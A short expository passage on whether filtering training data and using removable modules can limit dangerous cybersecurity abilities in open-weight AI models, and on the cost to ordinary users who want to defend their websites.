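Removing only the ability to write working attacks may not be enough, because a capable model could work them out from the knowledge it keeps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity, and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from filtered training data.

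Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible for such knowledge, whatever the method. Modules can still limit who loses access to it. A security team vetted by the developer could use the model with its cybersecurity module, while the public version runs without it. Members of the public who want to protect their websites would get worse help. How much worse depends on the overlap between H and U, which a developer could estimate by testing the public version on pairs of harmful and harmless questions like those of Kale and Harris.
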